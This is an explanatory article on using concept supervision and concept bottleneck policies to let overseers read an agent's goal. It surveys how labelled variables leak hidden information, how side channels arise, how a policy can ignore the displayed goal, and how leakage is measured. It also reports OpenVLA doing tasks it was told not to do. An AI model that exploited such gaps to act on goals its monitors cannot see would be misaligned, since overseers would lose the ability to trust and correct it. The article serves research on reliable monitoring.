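# How Much Concept Supervision Makes an Agent's Goals Faithfully Monitorable

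## Reading an agent's goal from a labelled internal variable

Concept supervision trains a neural network so that chosen internal variables match labels that people or other machines have attached to the training examples. Each variable stands for a concept, a property that a person can name and check, such as whether a knee x-ray shows a bone spur or whether a door is locked. Researchers first tried the method on image classifiers and later on agents, which are systems that choose one action after another in some environment. For an agent, the concept can be its goal, and a human or automatic overseer could then read the goal from the variable before the agent achieves it. How far the overseer can trust the reading depends on the amount and kind of labelling used to train the variable.

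For example, a hospital delivery robot might carry parcels between the pharmacy, the wards and a loading bay, and drive to a charger in the basement when its battery runs low. Its control network contains a variable, "current destination", with one value for each place, and a screen at the porters' desk shows the current value. An overseer at the desk lets the robot carry on if the screen shows "pharmacy", but stops it if the screen shows "loading bay" while the robot is carrying a controlled drug. These decisions are only as reliable as the link between the displayed value and whatever actually steers the robot.

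### Policy, reward, goal and concept

The robot's policy, π, is the rule that turns its situation into an action. The situation, or state, s, consists of camera images, position, battery level and the order the robot has received. The action is π(s), such as "turn left". Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the policy by trial and error so that it collects as much reward as possible over time. Reward is a number that the designers assign to what happens, such as plus one for a delivered parcel and a small deduction for every second on the way.

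Rewards and goals are easy to confuse. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat a goal as a representation that controls behaviour and combines with knowledge about the world. In the classic test from animal research, experimenters move the water in a maze, and if the rat soon stops running to the old spot, they conclude that it had a goal and not merely a habit. In reinforcement learning the reward function represents the goal, but a reward of 7 has meaning only through the ranking of policies that all the rewards together produce. Two reward functions with quite different numbers can therefore express the same preference, and some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones are beyond what any standard reward function can express. A simpler problem for the overseer at the desk is that they can't tell the robot's current destination from its reward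 function, because the function stays the same all day while the destination changes with every parcel.

"Current destination" is a goal concept, a human-understandable variable that describes what an agent is pursuing. Most concepts in this literature can be checked by observation, as when a radiologist looks for a bone spur on an x-ray. Nothing outside the robot settles what it is pursuing in the same way, so somebody has to decide where the label comes from. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained teams of simulated robots to play a version of tag. One of their labelled variables, Target, names the opponent that a robot should pursue, which a fixed rule sets to the nearest opponent until somebody tags it. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava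 and Aqlan (2026) instead labelled every step of a run with the goal that the run eventually reached. The hospital could use either approach, copying the label from the dispatcher's order or waiting to see where the robot ends up, and on most days the two labels would agree.

### Why a record of behaviour falls short

A log of the robot's movements is easy to collect, hard to fake and sufficient for many purposes. But the same corridor leads to the pharmacy lift, the loading bay and the charger, so for the first minute of a trip the log is consistent with all three destinations. An observer can tell from the log which one the robot was heading for only when it arrives, which can be too late.

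Failures are also ambiguous. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a language model navigating a grid may miss the goal square and still act sensibly on its own mistaken map. Similarly, a robot that stops outside a locked store cupboard may have been heading there, or it may have been trying to reach the pharmacy using a wrong floor plan. The overseer would want to respond differently in each case.

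The robot arm that Srivastava and Aqlan studied comes closest to the hospital's case. They tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, in a simulated scene with ten possible tasks. When they told it not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 95 of 120 runs, about as often as it completed a task when told to do it. A monitor based on uncertainty in the model's actions flagged only about a fifth of these 95 runs, which is unsurprising, since the arm was doing the wrong task competently. A goal probe, a small classifier fitted to the model's internal activity, flagged all 95.

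The probe also flagged the other 25 runs, in which the arm stalled and completed nothing. Its output followed the goal named in the instruction, with or without a "not", so a rule that searched the instruction for the word "not" would have done as well. The probe did better when the experimenters changed the instruction halfway through a run. It separated runs that ignored the change from runs that followed it with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for a monitor that predicted task success. But a second probe, which saw only the camera image and the instruction, scored 0.87. These results come from one model in one scene, but they show why an internal readout should be compared with outside observation.

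OpenVLA wasn't trained to keep its goal in a readable place, so the probe could only use the representations that were already there. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared probing an ordinary network with training on concept labels from the start, using a classifier of bird photographs. Simple probes on the ordinary network got about 9% of the concept values wrong, compared with about 3% for networks trained with concept labels. This lower error is the argument for building the labelled variable in during training.

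### The concept bottleneck policy

The usual way to build a labelled variable into an agent is a concept bottleneck, a layer of such variables that the model's decision is meant to pass through. In a policy, the bottleneck works in two steps.

1. A network g looks at the state and estimates the concepts: ĉ = g(s). For the robot, ĉ might hold "destination: pharmacy", "battery low: no" and "person ahead: yes".
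2. A second network f looks at ĉ, and only at ĉ, and picks the action.

The whole policy is then

π(s) = f(g(s)).

The design assumes that once the concepts are known, the input adds no further information about the output, as Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than a hundred works on such models. If the labelled concepts leave out something the task needs, the model performs worse, or its concept variables also encode the missing information in a way their labels don't show.

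Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, give the standard training objective for agents. Training lowers a single number, the loss, made of two parts:

L = L_RL + λ × L_C.

L_RL is the reinforcement learning algorithm's own loss, which falls as the policy collects more reward. L_C, the concept loss, measures how far the estimates in ĉ are from their labels, summed over the concepts. For a concept with categories, like the destination, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that g gives to the correct category. If the label is "pharmacy" and g gives it a probability of 0.7, the loss on that step is about 0.36, and it falls to zero as that probability rises to 1. The coefficient λ sets how much weight L_C gets relative to L_RL.

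Koh and colleagues established this design for classifiers. Their models graded the severity of arthritis from ten clinical concepts and named bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. They presented it as a return to an older idea, which systems for recognising faces and animals had used around 2009 before end-to-end networks overtook them. The first versions for agents were the concept bottleneck policies that Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2022, in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, and the tag-playing robots of Zabounidis and colleagues in 2023. Grupen's doctoral thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), gives a fuller account of the workshop paper's experiments in simulated games of cooking, cleaning and capture the flag.

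### Who shapes the variable: labels, reward or both

Koh and colleagues distinguished three ways of training the two halves, and for an overseer the choice matters more than it might seem.

In independent training, f learns to drive using the true destination, which the dispatcher types in, while g separately learns to estimate the destination from the state. f receives g's estimates only once the robot is deployed. Sequential training trains g first, freezes it, and then trains f on g's estimates, including its mistakes. Joint training adjusts both f and g at once with the combined loss. It is the only method in which the reward also changes g, shifting the destination variable towards whatever values help f get more reward.

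On the x-rays, the choice of training regime made little difference to accuracy. All three regimes had errors of 0.42 to 0.44 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, no worse than an ordinary network. Joint training misnamed 20% of the bird photographs, the other two regimes 24%, and an ordinary network 17.5%. Letting the task reshape the concepts therefore improved accuracy on the birds compared with the other two regimes, and Koh and colleagues favoured joint training. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, traced concept variables back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there.

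There is less evidence comparing sequential and joint training for agents. Grupen approximated sequential training by blocking the reward's influence on g, and found about the same final reward as with joint training in a simple simulated kitchen. Grupen takes this as a sign that joint training does not perform well by distorting the concepts. The evidence is weak, because a variable can carry extra information without affecting the score in an easy game. Ye and colleagues train g on labels alone, freeze it while f learns from reward, then collect new states and repeat the process. An agent needs this repetition because it reaches new states as its policy improves, whereas a classifier's training images stay the same.

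Another choice concerns what exactly f receives. With hard values, f gets a one for "pharmacy" and zeros for everything else. With soft values it gets g's probabilities, or the raw scores behind them, so that 0.91 and 0.97 are different inputs even though the screen shows "pharmacy" for both. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with hard values only. Its policies choose an action from a string of k zeros and ones, which can tell apart at most 2^k situations, and states that need different actions may end up with the same string. Soft values relieve that pressure, and they also leave room for information that nobody labelled. (Zabounidis and colleagues use the words differently: their "soft" models have an extra unlabelled path beside the concepts and their "hard" models have none.)

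The same choice affects interventions, in which someone sets a concept variable by hand and observes how the output changes. A hard value is easy to overwrite. With raw scores, it is unclear which number means "yes", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training. When they fed f probabilities instead, the joint bird model's error rose from 20% to 22%, but corrections by hand worked better.

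The design's main practical attraction is that it allows interventions. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the game of tag, Zabounidis and colleagues forced two defenders to take the same Target, and their team won less often, as one would expect if Target steers the robots. The overseer at the porters' desk could run a similar, smaller test by setting the destination to "charger" and seeing whether the robot turns round.

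### Four meanings of "how much"

A hospital that wants to know how much supervision the destination variable needs is asking about at least four quantities.

Label density is the share of training examples that carry a concept label. Zabounidis and colleagues used a program to label every example with its true concepts throughout 10 million training steps, a density of one. Human labellers could not label that many examples, so Ye and colleagues aimed to use only a few hundred or a few thousand labels.

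Concept coverage is the share of behaviour-relevant concepts that have any labels. High label density does not make up for low coverage. The strict version of the tag policy won 83% of two-against-two games with all five of its concepts, but 23% without the positions and orientations of the other robots, even though the remaining three concepts, including Target, were still labelled throughout.

The weight of the concept loss, λ, determines how strongly the labels influence training. In Grupen's games, a λ of up to 0.5 did not reduce reward compared with the same algorithm without concepts. Above 0.75 the reward fell, and from 5.0 it collapsed to zero in all but the easiest setting because the concept loss overwhelmed the task objective. If λ is too low, the variables can drift from their labels, even when every training example is labelled. This happened in a joint x-ray model that Koh and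 colleagues trained with λ at 0.01, where replacing the concept estimates with the true values made the predictions slightly worse. The right value differs between systems, and Koh and colleagues chose the same 0.01 for their main bird model.

It also matters which situations the labels come from. An untrained agent stays close to where it starts, and Ye and colleagues warn that a labelling budget used at that stage may miss concepts that matter only later. The hospital might label half of all trips, but only day-shift trips with a full battery, and so have no labels for the night when the battery runs down in the lift. Labelling a hundredth of all trips, drawn from every shift, could well serve the overseer better.

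People use the word "sparse" for several of these and for other things. Sparse supervision can mean few labelled examples or few labelled concepts. Knab and colleagues also apply the word to an f that uses only a few of the concepts, and to sparse autoencoders, which find many features inside a trained network without any concept labels, with only a few features active at a time. A sparse reward is one that arrives rarely. The claim that sparse supervision is enough can therefore be true in one of these senses and false in another.

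### When the overseer can rely on the reading

A goal is faithfully monitorable, in the sense that matters at the porters' desk, if its readout meets four requirements:

- it is accurate, so that the value on the screen matches what the robot is pursuing;
- it carries nothing hidden, so that f cannot find more in the variable than the destination;
- the robot acts on it;
- there is no side channel, meaning no unlabelled path by which information reaches the decision without passing through the labelled variables.

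Published work mostly reports concept accuracy, which measures how closely the variable matches its label on held-out examples. This is evidence about only the first of the four requirements, and any one of them can fail while the other three hold.

Suppose the hospital collected all its labels on day shifts, and at night g consistently swaps wards 5 and 6. "Lights off" is also a labelled variable, so f can undo the swap at night, and it will learn to do so because it is rewarded when the parcels arrive. The screen then shows ward 5 while the robot drives to ward 6, so the overseer is wrong about the destination all night. This happens even though every variable f uses has a label, the destination variable holds only a ward's identity, and overwriting that variable changes the robot's course.

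An overseer can still monitor a robot that misreads an order, as long as the robot acts on the misreading. If g maps an order for ward 5 to ward 6 and the robot sets off for ward 6, the usual score counts an error because the variable and label disagree. But the screen correctly shows where the robot is going, so the overseer can stop it. When Zabounidis and colleagues moved their strict tag policy from simulation to physical robots, the error rate of the Target variable rose from 20% to 92%, and the share of games won fell from 83% to 25%. Those figures don't show whether the robots were chasing the opponents that the variable named. If they were, an overseer could still have used the variable to tell which opponents they were chasing, even though the team played badly.

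A labelled variable can hide information from the overseer even when its label is correct. Suppose the destination is a soft value, which is 0.97 for "pharmacy" when the robot will drive straight there and 0.91 when it will first wait ten minutes at the charger. The screen correctly shows "pharmacy" both times, and the robot acts only on the variable, using nothing outside the bottleneck. But the overseer can't tell whether the robot will wait, because f depends on the exact value and the screen shows only the label.

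Even with a perfectly tight bottleneck, the robot may not act on the readout. Suppose parcel type is another labelled variable, and in training every box of medicine went to the pharmacy, every bag of linen to the wards and every crate to the loading bay. Then f could steer by parcel type and ignore the destination variable. That variable would still be correct on every ordinary trip and contain no hidden information, but setting it to "charger" by hand would not change the robot's movement. The first time a box of medicine was ordered to ward 3, the robot would take it to the pharmacy. Koh and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a network predicts the concepts as a by-product and makes its decision from the input by a separate route. Such networks identified birds more accurately than any of the bottleneck models, but editing their concepts did not change their decisions.

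Designers often add a side channel on purpose. Zabounidis and colleagues added an unlabelled path to the three-concept tag policy, and its win rate in two-against-two games rose from 23% to 51%, though results varied widely between training runs. If the hospital's engineers also pass some camera features straight to f, the robot may turn aside whenever the camera picks up the charger's green light, even if the destination variable is accurate, clean and used for most of the trip.

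A model can also have a side channel that nobody designed. OpenVLA produces each arm movement as a short series of numbers. To substitute a new goal, Srivastava and Aqlan overwrote the model's internal activity midway through its layers, at the position where their probe reads the goal. The first number changed almost completely to match the new goal. The other five they measured barely changed, because the model still has access to the original instruction when it computes them. The arm did not switch to the new task in any of 18 runs.

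## How a labelled variable comes to carry hidden information

A concept variable can match its label on every example and still carry other information that the rest of the network uses, which is called leakage. The delivery robot's two values for "pharmacy", 0.97 and 0.91, were an example. Researchers found leakage in image classifiers, and most measurements of it still come from them. A bottleneck policy has the same two parts, g and f, so the same mechanisms can operate in an agent, but classifier results don't establish how strong they would be there.

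### One concept with the accuracy of ten

To test for leakage, Margeloiu trained knee x-ray models with one concept each instead of all ten, and compared each model with an "oracle", a network that received only the true value of that concept. If the bottleneck works, a one-concept model shouldn't predict severity much better than its oracle. The oracles had severity errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained one-concept models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, hardly worse than the 0.42 that joint training gave with all ten concepts. A variable labelled for one clinical sign was therefore carrying most of the network's information about the severity of the disease. This was possible because the variable is a real number, which can hold more information than the few grades of a clinical sign.

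The one-concept models from sequential and independent training stayed close to their oracles, with errors from 0.56 to 0.79. Margeloiu therefore blamed joint training, which rewards g for predicting the severity early, and suggested that independent training may be the only regime that provides the intended benefits of concept bottlenecks.

The sequential results, though, give a slight reason to suspect that f finds extra information in g's estimates. Both regimes produce the same g, but only the sequential f learns from g's estimates. The sequential model had the lower error for all ten concepts, and for nine of them it also beat the oracle, by 0.02 to 0.09. Some of that gain could come from f learning to correct g's mistakes.

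### The parity experiment

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur without joint training. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset was odd or even, and the bottleneck had two labelled concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The correct value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every image. Because these labels never varied, they contained no information about parity, and a model that used only the concepts would be right 50% of the time.

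In sequential training, f learned to predict parity from the two probabilities output by a frozen g. The model was right 69% of the time. Every image had both labels, all the labels were correct, and g was trained without using parity.

The output for "is a 4" is a probability that depends on how far an image lies from g's boundary around the 4s, so an image that looks slightly like a 4 gets a slightly higher value than one that doesn't. These small differences show roughly where each image lies relative to the others, and f learned to predict parity from them. The "is a 4" variable had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the images vary most, and the "is a 5" variable had one of −0.67. Position along that direction alone is enough to predict parity with 86% accuracy.

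Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the test with 3s and 4s missing instead of 4s and 5s. Their model reached 67.3% accuracy with g's probabilities and 50.5% after they rounded the probabilities to zero or one. They also showed the effect with points on a plane. If the concept is "no" for every point, g learns a line with all the points on one side, and each point's probability encodes its distance from the line. In their example, f classified the points with 98% accuracy using those distances and 47% using the rounded concept.

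Even meaningless concepts can carry hidden information. Mahinpei and colleagues defined each "concept" as the side of a random plane in pixel space on which an image fell. With one such concept, f predicted parity from g's probabilities with 59% accuracy. Its accuracy rose to 92% with a hundred concepts, close to the 99% of a network given the image itself. This is a problem for an overseer who hopes to fix low concept coverage by labelling more concepts, because each additional soft variable also gives f another measurement of the input.

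Small design choices also affect how much hidden information a labelled variable carries. In an artificial task with three concepts, the true concepts supported 74.5% accuracy. With the same number and quality of labels, a sequential model reached 95.9% when g passed on raw scores and 89.5% when a standard function first mapped them to between 0 and 1.

### The price of a hidden bit

In sequential training, the hidden information is a by-product. Joint training can also optimize for it, because slightly distorting the concepts may lower the total loss. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which apply to both cats and dogs. Training can make g give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs. Both concepts still come out as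 "yes", but f can tell cats from dogs by comparing the two probabilities, so the task loss falls much more than the concept loss rises.

A made-up case shows how small the cost can be. Its numbers are arithmetic and come from no experiment. Suppose the robot has a binary goal variable, "heading for the charger". When this is true, g outputs either 0.9 or 0.8, and when it is false, either 0.1 or 0.2. A screen that rounds the value is right every time. But the choice between the two values can carry one extra bit, such as whether the corridor ahead is empty. If both values occur equally often, the mean concept loss, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is

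- with the hidden bit: ½ × (−ln 0.9 − ln 0.8) = ½ × (0.105 + 0.223) = 0.164
- without it, at a constant 0.9 or 0.1: −ln 0.9 = 0.105

The hidden bit raises the concept loss by 0.059. The total loss weights the concept loss by λ, so the hidden bit lowers the total loss whenever it lowers the task loss by more than 0.059λ.

For comparison, one bit can lower a classifier's cross-entropy loss by at most ln 2, or 0.693. With λ at 1, including the bit lowers the total loss if it cuts the classifier's loss by more than about a twelfth of that maximum. With λ at 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for their main bird model, less than a thousandth is enough. Only a λ of about 12 or more would prevent the bit from ever lowering the total loss. Reinforcement learning losses are on different scales, so the threshold for a real robot would be different.

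Other codes incur a smaller penalty. If g alternates between 0.99 and 0.98, the penalty is only about 0.005λ higher than for a constant 0.99, and f can still distinguish the two values. Raising λ increases the penalty for hidden information but doesn't prevent g from passing it to f.

The effect of label density depends on how the software averages the loss. Suppose a share d of the training steps have labels. If the software counts each unlabelled step as zero and averages over all steps, the penalty for carrying the bit falls to 0.059λd. Labelling one step in a hundred then has the same effect as dividing λ by a hundred. If the software averages over only the labelled steps, the penalty does not fall in this way.

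Even then, only labelled steps penalize the hidden bit. If the hospital labels only day shifts and g can tell night from day, g's output can stay at 0.9 by day and alternate between 0.9 and 0.8 at night without penalty. The average would look the same as if the labels came from every shift.

Labelling all the relevant concepts does not remove the problem either. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task from three independent concepts and trained a joint model with labels for all three. Each variable still predicted the two concepts it was not supposed to represent, with scores of 0.63 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

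### Keeping the task out of the encoder

If the task loss cannot change g, training does not reward g for distorting the concept, so the calculation above no longer applies. Grupen's blocked gradient and the training scheme of Ye and colleagues both shield g from the task loss in agents. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add that the probabilities then reflect g's confidence about the concept, whereas joint training can distort them into values that no person could interpret. But the parity model leaked even though its g was also trained without the task loss. As long as f learns from g's soft values, it can learn to use whatever by-products they contain.

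Independent training protects best against learned codes, because f never receives g's estimates during training and so cannot learn a code from them. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes the lower accuracy of this approach, when combined with hard values, to the two networks being unable to communicate during training. For an agent, this approach also needs the most labels, because f takes the true concepts as its input and every step it learns from must therefore be labelled. A dispatcher's system could supply the robot's destination at every step, but human labellers could not label every step for a concept that somebody has to judge by eye.

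Removing correlations between the variables is a weaker remedy, because uncorrelated variables can still share a great deal of information. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which forces the variables to be uncorrelated, and could still predict each of three digit concepts from any of the variables.

### Hard values

Rounding g's output before it reaches f turns both 0.9 and 0.8 into 1, which removes the hidden bit. When Lockhart and colleagues repeated the parity test, rounding alone brought accuracy back to chance.

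Mahinpei and colleagues found that soft values leak more than hard ones, but *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) mistakenly reports that they found hard values leak significantly more. In their experiment with random concepts, soft values predicted parity better than hard values at every number of concepts tested, by 3 percentage points with one concept and by 14 with a hundred. The survey's mistake may come from a remark in the original paper that even hard values of meaningless concepts can capture more about the data than one would expect. With a hundred such concepts, f reached 78% using hard values, which was still lower than with soft ones.

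Whether the 78% counts as leakage at all depends on the definition. Ragkousis and Parbhoo define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the correct output, ĉ the soft values, c the hard values, and H the uncertainty that remains about y. In words, it is how much the soft values reveal about the output to someone who already knows the hard ones. A hard value adds nothing to itself, so by this definition it cannot leak. The true answers to a hundred random questions about an image really do narrow down which image it is.

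Hard values can still carry hidden information by being wrong. If joint training shapes g through rounded values, g could output "charger" on some trips to the pharmacy as a signal to f. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) describes leakage as a problem for both soft and hard concepts. A hard signal is easier for the overseer to detect because it requires an outright error, which lowers concept accuracy wherever there are labels to check against, whereas the soft code in the made-up case left concept accuracy at 100%.

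Havasi and colleagues measured how much hard values reduce task accuracy. On hospital records, where the models predicted a warning score from 22 concepts such as "severe fever", the hard model was right 46.6% of the time and the best soft model 48.0%. On the bird photographs, the figures were 79.5% and 82.7%. However, the hard model got all 112 bird concepts right in 68.0% of photographs, compared with 47.9% for that soft model.

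A joint model with λ at 0.01 named the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs but got every concept right in only 0.1%. This measure is harsh, since a model that is right 97% of the time on each of 112 independent concepts would get them all right in about 3% of cases. Even so, the species accuracy barely suffered while the concepts deteriorated, which is hard to explain unless f was reading something other than the concepts. (The comparison on birds is not entirely clean, because the hard models had a more flexible f.)

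Part of the gap arose because the standard g estimates each concept separately, so it can't represent that fur and scales exclude each other. When Havasi and colleagues made g predict the concepts in sequence, each based on the earlier ones, the hard model reached 81.7% accuracy on species and got all the concepts right in 81.4% of photographs. They also added an unlabelled side channel for information missing from the concept set, which raises other problems.

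Rounding also discards uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which one class consisted of the points whose concept value could not be determined. A hard model scored 51.9% because its rounded concept values could not convey uncertainty. They then ran g many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, rounded each result, and averaged the rounded values. Accuracy rose to 95.2%, but the same method stayed at chance on the parity test.

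Lockhart and colleagues count this as uncertainty without leakage. Under Ragkousis and Parbhoo's definition it would be leakage, since the average gives f more information than the rounded value does. The practical solution for the porters' desk is to display the average. If the robot drives differently when it is unsure of its destination, the overseer needs to see that it is unsure.

### Minimal concept bottleneck models

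*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires a variable to contain its concept, but nothing in the objective requires it to contain only that, so a variable that encoded the entire image would also satisfy the objective. The paper's minimal concept bottleneck model adds this requirement through an information bottleneck, a penalty meant to reduce I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information that variable z_j gives about the input x when the true concept c_j is already known. This information is zero when all inputs with the same concept value produce the same distribution of z_j.

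Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large network, so they minimise an upper bound. Each concept value gets a fixed target t(c_j), which is 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". A concept with several values, like the robot's destination, gets a row of numbers with a 3 in the correct place and zeros elsewhere. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to g's output. Under these assumptions the bound reduces, apart from constants, to a squared distance, and the loss becomes

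L = L_task + β × Σ L_C,j + γ × Σ ‖z_j − t(c_j)‖².

The first two terms are the same as in an ordinary joint bottleneck, with β in place of λ. The third term pulls examples with the same label towards the same point.

For the made-up charger variable, the noise alone would make the hidden bit hard to recover. The values 0.9 and 0.8 correspond to raw scores of 2.20 and 1.39, which are 0.81 apart. With this noise, f could guess the bit correctly only about 66% of the time from one reading. A more reliable signal would need values further apart, and the penalty grows with the square of their distance from the target.

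Almudévar and colleagues tested the method on five image collections. In each, they left some factors unlabelled and measured how much the concept variables reduced uncertainty about those factors, beyond what the concept labels explained. In MPI3D, for instance, the task was to name an object's shape, and the unlabelled factor was its horizontal position. They filtered the images so that the labelled concepts and the position together determined the shape. The results compare an ordinary bottleneck with minimal ones at the lowest and highest γ, all in per cent.

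| Images | Hidden information: ordinary | Low γ | High γ | Task accuracy: ordinary | Low γ | High γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (artificial scenes) | 28.1 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (artificial scenes) | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
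| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 88.7 |

On the artificial scenes, a high γ removed all the hidden information that Almudévar and colleagues measured. Concept accuracy stayed at 100% there, and fell by at most half a percentage point on the photographs. Task accuracy fell to about the level of models with hard values, which scored 24.2% and 29.7% on the two artificial collections. The labelled concepts alone support no higher accuracy, so most of the ordinary bottleneck's near-perfect accuracy came from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues see this fall as a sign that the method works. A hospital's robot would then have a faithful display but could no longer do its job, so the hospital would have to label more concepts.

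With low γ on Shapes3D, the measured hidden information fell from 18.1% to 2.5%, but the model still named every shape correctly, which it could not do from the concepts alone. The measurement covered only the unlabelled factors, which were the colours of the floor and walls, and f doesn't need those colours if the variables carry the shape itself. A low score on the factors that were measured is therefore weak evidence that a variable carries no hidden information.

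The method achieved much less on photographs. The hidden information barely changed on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing it completely is still difficult for images that vary a lot. They also used much smaller penalties on the photographs, with γ no higher than 0.5, compared with up to 5 on the artificial scenes. The experiments don't show whether a stronger penalty would have worked or only reduced accuracy further.

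The same measurements show that rounding stops f from receiving the hidden information but leaves it in the raw scores. In MPI3D, the raw scores of a hard model that predicts its concepts one after another contained as much hidden information as those of the ordinary bottleneck, 28.2%. Rounding is sufficient at the porters' desk if f and the screen both get the rounded value and nothing else in the robot reads the raw score.

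Galliamov and colleagues use an information bottleneck with a different target. They penalise all the information the concepts carry about the input but reward information about the task's answer, including leaked information. On aPY, a collection of object photographs, their penalty raised the task accuracy of a soft joint model from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of an unrestricted network, while concept accuracy stayed at about 97%. They also report less leakage, but the accuracy figures can't support that claim, because a model whose answers improve while its concepts do not could also be leaking more.

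Both kinds of penalty come from experiments in which every training image had concept labels. In the minimal model, the penalty's target t(c_j) depends on the label, so the penalty has no effect at an unlabelled step. If the hospital labelled one step in a hundred, the other ninety-nine would shape the destination variable through the task loss alone, unless the engineers filled in the missing labels with g's own estimates. Wrong estimates would then make the penalty pull the variable towards the wrong destination.

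## Measuring the hidden information

Concept accuracy cannot detect leakage, because it only measures whether each variable falls on the correct side of a threshold. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained two classifiers on artificial scenes, with λ set to 0.1 and 0.01. Both scored 100% on the concepts and on the task. When f received the true concept values instead of g's soft ones, the model with λ at 0.1 stayed as accurate as before, but the other lost 67 percentage points because its f had been relying on something other than the concepts.

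High concept accuracy can even be a warning sign. Koh and colleagues cleaned their bird labels by majority vote, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, including a leg colour even when the legs aren't visible. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels with what annotators had recorded for each photograph and found that they agreed only about 82% of the time. A model that reported exactly what the annotators saw would therefore score about 82%. Ordinary bottleneck models score about 95%, which they can only do by recognising the species and filling in its typical features.

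### Information beyond the true goal

A more direct measure is how much the variable helps someone who already knows the true goal to predict behaviour. This is I(y; ĉ | c) from the discussion of hard values, but with the true labels as c, as in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. By this measure, a hard value also leaks if its error helps to predict behaviour.

Suppose an overseer logs 100 moments when the robot is at a junction (the numbers are invented). The left corridor is the shorter route to the charger, and the right corridor is the shorter route to everywhere else. If the shorter route is blocked, the robot takes the other corridor.

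| True goal | Value of "heading for the charger" | Turn | Moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 0.9 | left | 40 |
| Charger | 0.8 | right | 10 |
| Elsewhere | 0.1 | right | 40 |
| Elsewhere | 0.2 | left | 10 |

The rounded variable is right all 100 times. Someone who knows only the true goal can predict 80 of the 100 turns. This leaves an uncertainty of −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits per turn, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Someone who also sees the exact value can predict every turn, which removes all of this uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.72 bits.

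In a real network the values hardly ever repeat, so the overseer has to estimate the two uncertainties. Ragkousis and Parbhoo estimate them with decision trees. They first grow a tree that predicts the task from the true concepts, stopping when no further split is useful. At the end of each branch, they try to extend the tree using the soft values of the concepts on that branch, with the same minimum number of examples per leaf. Any extra split must come from leaked information, and the leakage is the amount by which the split reduces uncertainty. In the junction example, the tree first splits on the true goal, and a split between 0.8 and 0.9 in the charger branch then removes the remaining 0.72 bits.

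This method shows where the leakage is. Ragkousis and Parbhoo tried it on handwritten 6s, 8s and 9s, with length, thickness and width as the concepts, and got a tree with 15 branches. Three branches leaked after sequential training and six after joint training. In one branch, the true concepts gave 45% accuracy. Sequential training raised this to 58% with a leak of 0.230 bits, and joint training raised it to 81% with a leak of 0.968 bits. On the bird photographs, total leakage fell as they added concepts. Both results are what one would expect from other work, but they did not check the measured number of bits against a known amount.

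Trees split on one variable at a time, so they can miss a code spread over two. Suppose "person ahead" also has a higher and a lower value for each answer, and the robot waits whenever both variables take their higher value or both take their lower value. If all combinations are equally common, neither variable predicts the wait by itself, so no single split helps, even though the two variables together determine what the robot does.

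*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* estimates the same quantity with two classifiers. One predicts y from the true concepts alone, and the other also uses the soft values. The leakage estimate is the difference between their average losses. It will be too low if the classifier that sees the soft values can't decode the hidden information, and too high if the classifier that sees only the true concepts is too weak.

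The paper tested the estimates on artificial data with leakage set to 30 different levels. The estimates rose and fell with the leakage in nearly all settings. Gradient-boosted trees were the most reliable classifiers. Random forests were the least reliable and often gave negative estimates, although a quantity of information can't be negative. The experiments show that the estimates move in the right direction, but not that their size is correct.

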